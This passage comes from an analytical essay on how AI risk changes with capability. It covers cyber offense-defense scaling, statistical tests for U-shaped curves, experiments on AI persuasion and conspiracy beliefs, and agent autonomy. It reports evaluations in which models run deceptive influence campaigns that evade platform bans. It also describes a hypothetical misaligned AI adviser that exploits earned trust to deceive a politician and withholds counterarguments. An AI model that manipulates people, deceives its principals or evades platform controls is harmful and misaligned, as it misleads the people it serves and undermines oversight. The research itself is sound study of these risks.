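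The other mechanism involves attackers and defenders who improve together. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, modeled ground invasions and cyberattacks. In their models, growing investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

Their cyberattack model concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other. The attacker has a usable flaw when it finds one (probability p) that the defender has missed (probability 1 − p), so the expected number is

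100 · p · (1 − p)

This gives 9 flaws at p = 0.1, 25 at p = 0.5 and 9 again at p = 0.9. At p = 0.1, the attacker finds only 10 flaws, one of which the defender has already found. The attacker finds 90 at p = 0.9, but the defender has already found 81 of them. Better tools for finding flaws raise p for both sides, so they help attackers until p reaches 0.5 and defenders after that.

An invasion works similarly. A small army cannot cover a whole border, so the attacker can concentrate its forces at a weak point. If both armies grow, the defender can eventually defend the whole border well, which leaves extra attackers no weak point to break through.

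The later fall depends on several conditions, including that the defender can cover every point of attack and that full coverage of a point stops the attack there. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defense meets the first condition, because interceptors launched in huge numbers would get in each other's way. The second condition fails if, for example, there is one interceptor for every missile and each has an 80% chance of stopping its missile. On average, 2 out of 10 missiles then get through, and 20 out of 100, so adding weapons on both sides helps the attacker.

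Software may not meet the conditions either. Programmers introduce new flaws, which the simple model leaves out, and defenders must find flaws faster than programmers add them. Defenders also have to keep up with attackers. If attackers reach p = 0.9 while defenders are still at 0.5, attackers have 45 usable flaws. But if both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which favors the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that the short-term effect of automation is ambiguous.

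These mechanisms make it unsafe to assume any particular shape for the risk curve. With the 100 flaws, risk rises between p = 0.1 and p = 0.5 and falls between 0.5 and 0.9, so someone who studied only one of those ranges would miss the reversal.

### Measuring the curve

A test for a risk reversal should begin by holding safeguards and use constant. The systems should have the same filters and permissions, and the same kinds of people should use them for the same tasks, equally often. The easiest way to do this is to run older and newer systems side by side. Data from real use rarely meets these conditions, so the assessor should record what else changed.

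The next step is to measure risk at three or more levels of capability. Three is the minimum for seeing a fall and then a rise, and it works only if the middle level is near the bottom of the dip. More levels give a better idea of where the turning point is.

The next step is to measure competence failures and capability-enabled harms separately. Suppose an assessor gives 10,000 tasks to a system at each of three capability levels and counts the incidents, all equally severe.

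| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence failures | 180 | 120 | 90 |
| Capability-enabled harms | 10 | 40 | 90 |
| All incidents | 190 | 160 | 180 |

The total falls by 30 and then rises by 20. Those changes are only 1.6 and 1.1 times their standard errors, which measure how much such figures vary by chance, so both could be due to chance. The separate counts in the first two rows are much clearer, since each change is more than twice its standard error. They show that both mechanisms are at work, which the total alone could not show. They don't prove that the total falls before it rises, because that depends on which count changes faster.

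The two components usually need different methods. An assessor can count everyday mistakes, such as the failures of AI agents on routine tasks. Catastrophic misuse is too rare to count, so experts have to estimate its risk, and their estimates are far less certain. Adding the two into one number hides how much of the curve depends on each kind of evidence.

The last step is to check that risk clearly falls to the left of the supposed minimum and clearly rises to the right. The most common statistical method does not check this.

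### Why fitting a parabola misleads

Researchers who suspect a U-shape often fit a parabola to their data. If the curve bends significantly and its lowest point is within the range of the data, they conclude the relationship is U-shaped. This method can go wrong on data like the competence failures from case B, which decrease at every step and so contain no reversal.

| Capability level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
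|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual risk | 36 | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Best-fitting parabola | 33.9 | 21.4 | 12.5 | 7.3 | 5.6 | 7.5 |

The best-fitting parabola is 33.9 − 14.3c + 1.8c², which has its minimum at level 3.97. It accounts for 96% of the variation in the data, and its curvature is statistically significant (p = 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05). By the common standard, this is a risk reversal with a turning point near level 4. A developer who believed this result would stop improving the system at level 4, even though level 5 is safer.

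The parabola goes wrong because it cannot level off. To fit a steep fall followed by a gentler slope, it has to turn upward at the end. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn found a likely case of this in a study reporting that people are most creative with a moderate amount of AI, based partly on a survey of 188 workers and their supervisors. Simonsohn (2025) explains in *Bending Over Backwards* that 38% of the workers were near the bottom of the seven-point scale of AI use and less than 10% were near the top. Creativity rose steeply with AI use among the light users. The parabola followed that rise and then had to come down among the heavy users, where there was little data to constrain it. When Simonsohn removed the lightest users, the downturn among the heaviest users disappeared.

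There are two better tests. Lind and Mehlum (2007), in *With or Without U?*, point out that the common standard fails when a relationship is curved but never changes direction. Their test looks at the slope of the fitted curve at both ends of the data. It supports a U-shape only if the slope is significantly negative at the low end and significantly positive at the high end.

Lind and Mehlum tried this on data from 29 countries, in which inequality seemed to rise with national income and then fall. The bend in the curve was 2.9 times its standard error, but the downward slope at the high end was only 1.85 times its standard error. The rise and fall was still statistically significant, but the evidence for it was weaker than the usual method suggested.

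On the six risk figures, their test gives the right answer, because the parabola's upward slope at level 5 is not significant (p = 0.11). However, the test relies on a fitted curve, usually a parabola. Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, objects that in this form it is valid only if the true relationship is a parabola, which researchers cannot know. For example, if a second assessor reported the same six numbers, giving twelve data points, the test would find a significant rise at level 5 (p = 0.01), even though risk still falls at every step.

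Simonsohn instead fits two separate straight lines, one to the low values and one to the high values. There is a U-shape if the lines slope in opposite directions and both slopes are significant. The lines do not have to meet, because they only measure the average slope in each region. For the six risk figures, a line through levels 0 to 2 falls by 12 per level and a line through levels 3 to 5 falls by 1.5 per level, so there is no reversal. In the creativity survey, the two-lines test showed no significant reversal either (p = 0.81).

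Simonsohn chooses where to split the data with a procedure called "Robin Hood", which moves the split to strengthen the weaker line at the expense of the stronger one. In simulations, it detected real U-shapes more often than the other ways of splitting the data that he tried. The original version of the test found false U-shapes about 20% of the time when the data were much noisier in one region than in the other, and Simonsohn corrected this by changing how the test calculates standard errors. According to *Two Lines* (Simonsohn, 2018), fitting a parabola instead can produce false positives 100% of the time in some situations, for example by finding a U-shape in a logarithm, which only rises.

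An assessor with only four or five AI systems to compare will often get an insignificant result from either test, even if the dip is real. Such a result leaves open whether risk dips first or rises throughout.

### Errors that look like a reversal

Four other errors can produce a false reversal or hide a real one.

The simplest error is to rely on two data points. In case B, measuring only levels 0 and 5 would show risk falling from 36 to 31, while measuring only levels 0 and 6 would show it rising from 36 to 41.1. Both comparisons would miss the minimum of 16 at level 2. A conclusion that flips when one of the levels changes slightly is a sign of this error.

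Another mistake is to confuse capability with the date. Newer systems are usually more capable, so a chart of harm by year can look like a chart of harm by capability. But other things change with time too. In cybercrime, ransom payments can vary greatly from one year to the next. The break-in period is also partly an effect of time, since people can learn a system's limits without any change to the system. The assessor can check for this by measuring an old system again. If its risk has changed since the first measurement, something other than capability is responsible.

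Wider use causes a similar problem. Suppose a system causes 100 incidents in a million tasks, and its more capable successor causes 150 in three million. Total incidents have risen by half, but the rate has fallen from 100 to 50 per million tasks. A developer who wants to know whether the new system is safer needs to compare the rates. The total matters to a government deciding how many ambulances or investigators it needs, but it does not show how the improvement in capability affected risk.

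Finally, a revised estimate can look like a change in risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, human experts expected AI to increase the losses from ransomware attacks on small businesses far more than simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. If an assessor used simulated experts for one AI system and human experts for the next, the risk would seem to rise sharply even if the systems were identical.

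The way experts express uncertainty can have the same effect. Suppose they think an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million. The expected loss is $5.9 million. If a later group considers only losses between $1 million and $3 million, the expected loss drops to about $2 million, even though nobody has found a reason to think large losses have become less likely. The remedy is to re-estimate every level with a single method whenever the method changes.

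### What two levels can establish

The same cyber model shows how much we can learn by comparing two levels of AI capability. Its "current" level is the best AI of October 2025, which could solve 55% of the hacking puzzles in one benchmark and 12.5% of the tasks in a second benchmark based on real software flaws. Its "saturated" level is an AI that could solve everything in both benchmarks, and the estimated losses are higher at that level.

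If the estimates are right, risk does not keep falling all the way from the current level to the saturated one, and if it has a single minimum, that minimum comes before the saturated level. We cannot tell from the estimates whether risk is already rising at the current level. It could fall a little further before it rises, in which case the next small improvement would reduce the danger.

There is more evidence for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. Nine human experts estimated the risk at several levels between the easiest and hardest benchmark tasks, and their combined estimates rose at every step. This counts against a dip, though seeing all the tasks together may have encouraged the experts to give steadily rising answers. The simulated experts' estimates went up and down, with several dips. They sometimes assigned less risk to an AI that could do a harder task, although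 their instructions said that it could do all the easier ones too.

The model's baseline, in which attackers have no useful AI, should not be treated as a third level, because moving from it changes use as well, with attackers going from working without AI to relying on it. The dips in the espionage scenario and one ransomware scenario therefore do not establish risk reversals. The simulated experts explained the fall partly by suggesting that the AI of the time would mislead attackers and slow them down. Attackers could avoid that by not using it, and even the simulated experts thought the most skilled attackers could limit the problem.

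The researchers' other explanation is that the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline did and so left out some of the largest losses. That would change the estimate without changing the risk. No human experts estimated the effect of AI in either scenario, so the case for a real dip in risk is weak.

The model could not have shown whether risk from AI as a whole fell before it rose, because it covers only deliberate attacks. It leaves out competence failures, such as an AI coding assistant accidentally introducing a security flaw, which should cause less harm as systems improve. The researchers also left out new defenses that people might build with the same AI, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If defenders eventually catch up, losses could fall again at high levels of capability, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, but an estimate that holds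 defenses fixed would not show that decline.

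## Persuasion: one skill that corrects and misleads

In many accounts of persuasive AI, a mildly persuasive system informs people, for example by talking someone out of a false belief about vaccines, while a highly persuasive one manipulates them. This could be a net-benefit reversal, in which each gain in persuasiveness does more harm and the benefits eventually stop growing. It could also be a risk reversal, in which people first become less misinformed and then more so. But these accounts would be wrong if persuasion worked as well for falsehood as for truth at every level. Its effect would then depend on who used it, and a stronger persuader would only make that effect larger.

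Researchers can test this more directly than most claims about AI risk, because they can ask people what they believe before and after a conversation.

### Persuasive is not the same as manipulative

Rational persuasion changes people's minds by giving them reasons they can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses their judgment with invented evidence, a misleading choice of facts or emotional pressure. The difference is in the method and has little to do with how well it works. A mathematical proof convinces almost everyone who follows it without manipulating them, and a clumsy lie is manipulative even if nobody believes it.

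How an AI persuades people is also separate from whether its conclusion is true. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for or against conspiracy theories. When a model with its safeguards removed argued against a theory, about 12% of its claims were false, so some people moved toward the truth partly because of bad evidence. A model told to use only accurate arguments still persuaded some people of false theories by picking suggestive facts and leaving out the context. This is called paltering, and it is hard to fact-check because each statement is true.

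So the two-stage story needs some reason to expect stronger persuaders to be less honest, or to serve worse aims. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, points to training, where it is easy to measure whether a conversation changed someone's mind but hard to measure whether it left them better informed. At $20 an hour, $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute conversations in which people report their opinions afterwards. Even developers who don't want to build a persuader may train on customers' approval, which tends to produce systems that tell people what they want to hear.

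### What makes an AI persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of the question. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 AI models that was trying to change their view, and rated the statement again. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

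Bigger models were slightly more persuasive. Among models with the same later training, using ten times as much computing power in the initial training added 1.8 percentage points to the effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, about the same size but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. The most effective of eight strategies was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, which raised the effect from 8.3 points to 10.6.

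Developers can also make small models persuasive. A small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a second model picked the most promising of a dozen or more draft replies at each turn. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a similar effect with written texts. Among 835 Americans, a small model's texts changed attitudes by 0.3 standard deviations more after the model was trained on persuasive arguments than before. Texts by GPT-4, a much larger model without that training, changed attitudes no more than neutral texts did.

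By 2026, AI was more persuasive than experts in text conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to prepare. The debaters changed people's agreement by 8.3 points, and the AI changed it by 4.6 points more. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practicing against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, and they still lost by 4.1 points. The researchers then made the AI write messages of about 50 words and wait about a minute and a half before sending each one, as the debaters did. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

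Without those limits, the AI wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in less than a second. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness. Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to come from how much evidence, or apparent evidence, it can produce in a few minutes. That skill doesn't obviously favor the truth. AI using the same skills also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did, so the benefits of persuasion go beyond correcting mistakes.

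### How much truthful use is enough?

The study by Costello and colleagues is the most useful here because it measured persuasion in both directions. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. A fact-check rated 91% of the theories as false.

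In Study 1, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the rise and the fall was not statistically significant.

We can use these figures to work out how much truthful use is needed for AI persuasion to do good on average. Treat all the theories as false and count only points of belief. If q is the share of persuasive conversations in which the AI argues for the truth, the average change in false belief is

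13.6 × (1 − q) − 12.1 × q

This is zero when q = 13.6 / (13.6 + 12.1) = 0.53, so the average effect is good only if more than 53% of conversations are truthful. Given the uncertainty in the difference between the two effects, the break-even share could be from about 48% to 58%.

| Model | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory | Fall in belief when arguing against it | Break-even share of truthful use |
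|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 53% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, told to be truthful | 4.6 | 11.0 | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 39% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 53% |

OpenAI's standard safeguards made little difference, since the ordinary GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories just as readily. A single instruction to use accurate arguments lowered the break-even share to 29%. With that instruction, the model sometimes argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and it was less convincing even when it did promote the theory. Its ability to correct false beliefs hardly changed.

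These shares assume that adding a point of false belief does as much harm as removing one does good. Someone who weights harm three times as heavily as benefit (λ = 3) would need 77% truthful use in Study 1, and 55% with the truth instruction.

Suppose a more skilled AI is twice as effective at both correcting and misleading people. With 80% truthful use, the average conversation in Study 1 would lower false belief by 7 points, or 14 after doubling. With 30% truthful use, it would raise false belief by 6 points, or 12 after doubling. If skill increases both effects equally, it makes the net result larger but can't change its sign, because the break-even share of truthful use stays at 53%.

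In newer models, the two effects seem to grow roughly in proportion. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 20.1 points on average when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 20.3 when they argued against, compared with 11.9 and 12.9 for the standard GPT-4o. Both effects grew by 60 to 70%, while the break-even share moved only from 48% to 50%. This is weak evidence for exact proportionality, because the figures come from separate experiments and the individual models vary a good deal. But it gives no support to the idea that stronger persuaders are better at misleading than at correcting.

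A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, complied with only 21% of the instructions to promote a theory and usually argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14 points even among people it was told to mislead, so no mix of the two instructions would have made its average effect harmful. GPT-5.2 was one of the most advanced models of its time, and its results differed because of how it responded to the instruction, which is a matter of safeguards. The curves in this analysis hold safeguards fixed.

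### Points of belief are not all equal

The balance looks better on other measures. In Study 1, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. If only such large changes matter, the break-even share is 7 / (7 + 16), or 30%.

In the last experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked people to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. After an AI argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favor fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. After Claude or Grok argued for the theory, the share willing to post in its favor rose by less than 9 points, which was not quite statistically significant. Gemini's arguments for it produced no clear change. When the models followed their instructions,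 corrections changed what people would share about three times as much as deceptions did. On that measure, corrections would offset deceptions if 25% of use were truthful. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, though nobody in the study posted anything.

Deceptions were also easy to undo. In Study 1, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them and gave them a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. If everyone who heard a false argument also heard the correction, even misleading conversations would leave people better informed, but outside an experiment nobody has a duty to provide that correction.

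The calculation above is least reliable when a few beliefs matter far more than the rest. Suppose an AI corrects minor errors in 99 conversations and convinces a head of government of one falsehood in another. It would count as almost entirely beneficial by this calculation, because it was truthful in 99% of its conversations.

### Does stronger persuasion lead to worse uses?

The average effect can change sign as skill grows only if something else changes too, such as the mix of uses. If the truthful share fell from 80% to 40% while both effects doubled, the average conversation would go from lowering false belief by 7 points to raising it by 6.6.

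None of these experiments measured how people use persuasive AI in real life. The mix of helpful and harmful uses could plausibly get worse. Barnes estimates that hundreds of billions of dollars a year go to digital advertising and tens of billions to propaganda, so a tool that clearly worked would find buyers. The cheap training method described above also means that safeguards on a company's best models would not stop someone from turning a small open model into a good persuader. But health services, charities and teachers would also want a better persuader.

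Developers have started to test whether a model could run a deceptive campaign by itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a test in which the model has to run a campaign on simulated social media platforms for several simulated weeks. It creates accounts, posts from them and works around bans. One campaign aims to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other aims to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic ran the test on versions of its models with reduced safety training to see what they were capable of.

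| Model | Discouraging voters (out of 32) | Inflaming divisions (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Anthropic had judged Opus 5 well below the level needed to run such an operation autonomously. Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the company's higher threshold, which describes a model that can run deceptive operations from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build relationships and change beliefs over the long term without the target noticing. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive, because the scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish strong models and because Claude simulated the targets. The fully trained version of Mythos 5.1 refused both campaigns. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5,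 published three weeks later, that model was slightly less capable at the task than Mythos 5.1.

These results show that one person could soon do what used to take a team. But nobody ran a matching test with an honest campaign, such as one to counter a vaccine rumor, so we can't conclude that the mix of uses will get worse. A model that can manage dozens of accounts and adapt to setbacks would presumably help an honest campaign too, although honest campaigners have less use for fake accounts.

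Even if the mix gets worse, R(c) would not reflect that, because R(c) holds use fixed. The cause would be a change in who uses the technology, as with the adoption figures in the previous section. A government would still care, but it could restrict certain uses without restricting the capability.

### Does accuracy fall as persuasiveness rises?

In the 2025 experiments, greater persuasiveness often came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims, of which 81% were accurate. When the newer GPT-4o used the most persuasive strategy, giving lots of facts, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. This version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 points lower. Picking the most persuasive draft replies made the open models 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate.

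The researchers also estimated what would happen if someone combined all the most persuasive choices. Such an AI would make 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The average in the study was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. That works out as follows:

| | Accurate claims per conversation | Inaccurate claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average condition | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| Most persuasive condition | 15.5 | 6.6 |

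People who talk to the most persuasive AI hear about seven times as many false claims, but also three times as many true ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on the harm weight, which is how much harm a false claim does relative to the good a true one does. The more persuasive AI adds 10.8 true claims and 5.7 false ones, so net value has risen for anyone who sets the weight below 1.9 and fallen for anyone who sets it higher. Harm has risen either way, which is the pattern of a net-benefit reversal.

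However, these systems' persuasiveness does not seem to come from lying. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The conspiracy experiments also suggest this. Among the three new models that readily promoted conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro had the most false claims (89%) and the smallest effect, while Claude Opus 4.6 had the fewest (41%) and the largest effect. More likely, models make false claims because they run short of good evidence when they have to produce many claims quickly. If so, developers could make models more accurate without making them less persuasive. One training method in the 2025 study raised accuracy by about 5 points with no significant change in persuasiveness.

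Listeners won't force developers to do it. In the study with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that the persuader had made things up. True and false claims were about equally persuasive.

The trade-off did not hold among models with the same later training, where the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. So persuasion has no single risk curve, even with use held fixed. Accuracy may rise with persuasiveness if a developer makes a system more capable in general, but it will probably fall if the developer trains the system specifically to persuade. An assessor has to say whether the horizontal axis represents general capability or training to persuade.

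### Do corrections run out before deceptions do?

The best argument for a reversal is that a person whose beliefs are mostly right has only a few mistakes to correct, but could come to believe any number of false things.

In this invented example, everyone's belief in a false claim starts at 20 out of 100. Each level of persuasive skill raises or lowers that belief by 10 points, until it reaches 0 or 100. The skill is used truthfully 80% of the time.

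| Skill level | Fall in belief from a truthful conversation | Rise in belief from a misleading conversation | Average belief in the false claim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 4 | 20 | 40 | 12 |
| 6 | 20 | 60 | 16 |
| 8 | 20 | 80 | 20 |

Up to level 2, more skill leaves people better informed. Beyond that, more skill reduces the net benefit, because truthful conversations have nothing left to correct while misleading ones keep getting more effective. The net benefit falls to zero at level 8, the break-even level, even though the mix of uses never changes and truthful persuasion never gets weaker.

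For an extremely strong persuader, the share of uses that must be truthful to break even depends only on how strongly people believe the false claim beforehand. If their belief is b%, perfect correction lowers it by b points and perfect deception raises it by 100 − b points, so the break-even share is (100 − b)%. That is 80% in this example, where b is 20, and 98% for a falsehood that hardly anyone believes, with b at 2.

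In the conspiracy experiments, the average starting belief was about 55, which gives a break-even share of 45%. From that starting point, with 80% truthful use, false belief would keep falling however skilled the AI became. Costello and colleagues chose people who were unsure because believers and skeptics differ in many other ways that could have distorted the comparison. Starting near the middle also gave corrections and deceptions about equal room to work, so the experiments could not have detected corrections running out of room. Costello and colleagues list people who already reject a theory as a subject for future work.

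Deception may have limits of its own. Barnes argues that people who were easy to manipulate would have done badly throughout human evolution, so we should not expect to find simple tricks that work on everyone. Barnes also notes that past attempts at mass political persuasion have had small effects. The newer experiments partly weaken that second point, since conversations with AI now change attitudes by more than 10 points, but the changes fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. Adding more claims also brings diminishing returns. Going from about 12 claims per conversation to 37 added 4.2 points. If the pattern holds, another 4 points would take more than 100 claims, which few people would read.

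### The case for a net-benefit reversal

One argument for seeing persuasion as a net-benefit reversal is that harm keeps growing with skill after benefit stops. A system that cannot change anyone's mind cannot mislead them, whatever its user intends, so harm starts near zero. It then grows with skill, as it did between GPT-4o and the newer models. Benefit also grows, but only until there are no useful corrections left to make.

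Barnes adds a reason to expect the harm to speed up. Religions, political movements and other ideologies already compete for followers, and the ones that spread most aggressively tend to grow. Being true helps an idea spread, and so far every group has seen many of its members' children abandon its beliefs or has had to face opposing views. Very persuasive AI could remove those obstacles, and an idea's success would then depend more on who promoted it and less on whether it was true. In the worst case, Barnes expects stable authoritarian rule or isolated groups that can no longer reason with each other.

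This is a claim about society as a whole, so experiments on single conversations cannot test it. They do support one step in the argument, that people accept false claims about as readily as true ones when an AI presents them well. Barnes was unsure how much persuasion mattered, and guessed it was perhaps a tenth as serious as the standard problem of AI systems pursuing the wrong goals.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) connects the two problems through a hypothetical politician whose AI adviser is nearly always right. The politician once ignored its warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Later the AI tries to get rid of a human adviser by claiming that he is secretly working against the politician. It can be persuasive without arguing brilliantly because it has earned the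 politician's trust, other staff rely on the same AI, and when asked for the evidence on the other side it supplies only the weakest. The politician has no special reason to doubt this claim more than the AI's many earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

If this is right, usefulness makes a system dangerous, because each piece of good advice makes a later lie more believable. Persuasion has been found to fade, but an adviser that someone consults every day can repeat itself. The lie would also be harder to correct, because the AI may decide which counterarguments reach the politician. A second AI could expose the lie, but only if it had access to the same information and was not cooperating with the first.

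The experiments offer mixed evidence on the role of trust. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, by 5.4 points for each standard deviation of trust. But frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Perhaps people learn what AI gets wrong by using it, or people who are hard to persuade use it more. The argument also depends on the AI trying to deceive people. Better persuasion makes such an AI more harmful, but it does not explain why the AI would try to deceive.

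### The case for a risk reversal

On the other reading, false belief is itself the danger. People who wrongly think a vaccine is deadly are at risk before any AI talks to them. A modestly persuasive AI reduces that risk, and the table above shows how a much more persuasive one might bring it back. This reading counts averted harm as a reduction in risk. Anyone who counts it as a benefit instead will describe the same table as a reversal in net benefit.

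For the argument not to depend on how benefits and harms are counted, it would have to show that the harm AI itself causes falls at first. The best candidate is accidental misinformation, because more capable models make fewer factual errors. If the harm from these errors at first shrank faster than the harm from deliberate deception grew, the total would fall before it rose.

Larger models with the same later training were more accurate, which is some evidence that such mistakes become rarer. This pattern did not hold for the most advanced models in the 2025 study. GPT-4.5 got more than 30% of its claims wrong, while GPT-3.5, released more than two years earlier, was about 13 percentage points more accurate. All of these models were trying to persuade people, so the figures may not apply to a model that is only answering questions. A mistake also does less harm if the system making it is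 unconvincing, so an improvement that halves the number of errors but makes each one twice as believable leaves the total harm unchanged.

### Which reading fits better, and how to find out

If there is a reversal, the evidence favors one in net benefit over one in risk. Harm from deliberate deception grows with skill, and nobody has shown that accidental misinformation falls fast enough to outweigh that growth at low skill levels. A net-benefit reversal also requires the benefits to level off, which is plausible but untested. Up to the skill level of the models tested in early 2026, corrections grew about as fast as deceptions. For now, whether persuasive AI does good depends more on safeguards and the mix of uses than on its level of skill.

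An experiment could settle much of this. It would use one model at five levels of persuasiveness, so that differences between companies' safeguards would not affect the results. At the lowest level, the model would write at human speed and length, which cuts the number of claims by two-thirds. The researchers would relax those limits in steps, and at the highest level they would also have a second model pick the most persuasive replies. They would fact-check the claims at each level to see whether accuracy also changed.

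At every level, one group would talk to an AI that argued for a false claim, and a second to one that argued against it. To measure accidental misinformation, a third group would talk to an AI that answered questions about the claim as well as it could. The participants should include people who firmly reject the false claim, people who firmly believe it, and people who are unsure. The researchers would have to correct every deception afterwards, as Costello and colleagues did, but they could wait a day for a random part of each group and ask what those people believed before correcting them.

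Study 1 used 1,092 people to compare the two directions of persuasion to within about 2.5 points. Repeating that comparison at five levels, for three kinds of starting belief, would take about 16,500 people, plus perhaps half that number for the AI that only answers questions. The total would be about a third of the number in the 2025 experiments.

If corrections and deceptions keep growing in proportion in all three groups, there is no reversal, and policy should focus on uses and safeguards. If corrections level off while deceptions keep growing, persuasion has a net-benefit reversal, and where it occurs depends on what people already believe. For a risk reversal, false beliefs caused by the AI's honest mistakes would have to fall from one capability level to the next by more than those caused by deliberate deception rise. To combine the results into a single curve, the researchers would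 also need to know the real mix of uses. AI companies could estimate this from their own records, except for open models that people run on their own computers.

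## Autonomy: fewer mistakes, larger stakes

An experiment on persuasion can keep the number of conversations the same as the AI improves, but outside experiments, people give a better system more to do. This matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as web browsers and code editors. A better agent makes fewer mistakes, but it also gets bigger jobs and less supervision, so total harm can rise or fall.

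### Ability and permission

"Autonomy" can mean what a system is able to do unaided or what it is permitted to do unaided. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes both for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's most capable model that April. The model could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. Anthropic's staff let it work as an agent across the company's research and engineering, sometimes with little human interaction, but did not let it manage access controls, which determine who can use which systems.

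*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses "autonomy" to mean permission, defining it as the extent to which developers design an agent to act without its user. It names five levels after the user's role. An operator does the planning and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time. A consultant gives feedback while the agent plans and acts. Approvers and observers have still less to do. To show that ability does not determine the level, the essay describes how one agent, with the same model and tools, would handle the same research request with the user in different roles. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a simple one that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised.

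The essay treats access to tools separately and calls it agency. But access and supervision are both forms of permission, because a company can change either without changing the model.

Some researchers argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risks to people, especially to their safety, increase as people cede more control. This argument compares a closely supervised agent with a similar agent that is permitted to do more on its own, so it doesn't show whether a more capable agent is more dangerous than a less capable one. Even if every agent becomes riskier with more permission, more capable agents could still be less risky at every level of permission.

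Giving an AI agent more permission to act on its own usually increases the risk of harm. Someone who checks each step can stop some of the failures, and an agent that has no access to a company's bank account cannot empty it. But ceding control of a job to the agent can reduce harm if the agent is more reliable at it than the person who would otherwise do the job or overrule the agent.

The risk curve R(c) plots risk against ability, c, while the agent's use stays fixed, including what it is permitted to do. An agent therefore has a different curve for each level of permission. When people give a better agent more freedom, they increase c and move to a different curve at the same time.

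### How delegation changes the total

In an invented example, an agent fails at 2% of its 1,000 tasks. Each failure does one unit of harm, for a total of 20 units. A better agent fails at 0.5% of its tasks.

| Agent and use | Tasks | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Total harm | Harm per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker agent | 1,000 | 2% | 1 | 20 | 0.02 |
| Better agent, same tasks | 1,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 5 | 0.005 |
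| Better agent, more tasks | 5,000 | 0.5% | 1 | 25 | 0.005 |
| Better agent, more tasks with higher stakes | 5,000 | 0.5% | 3 | 75 | 0.015 |

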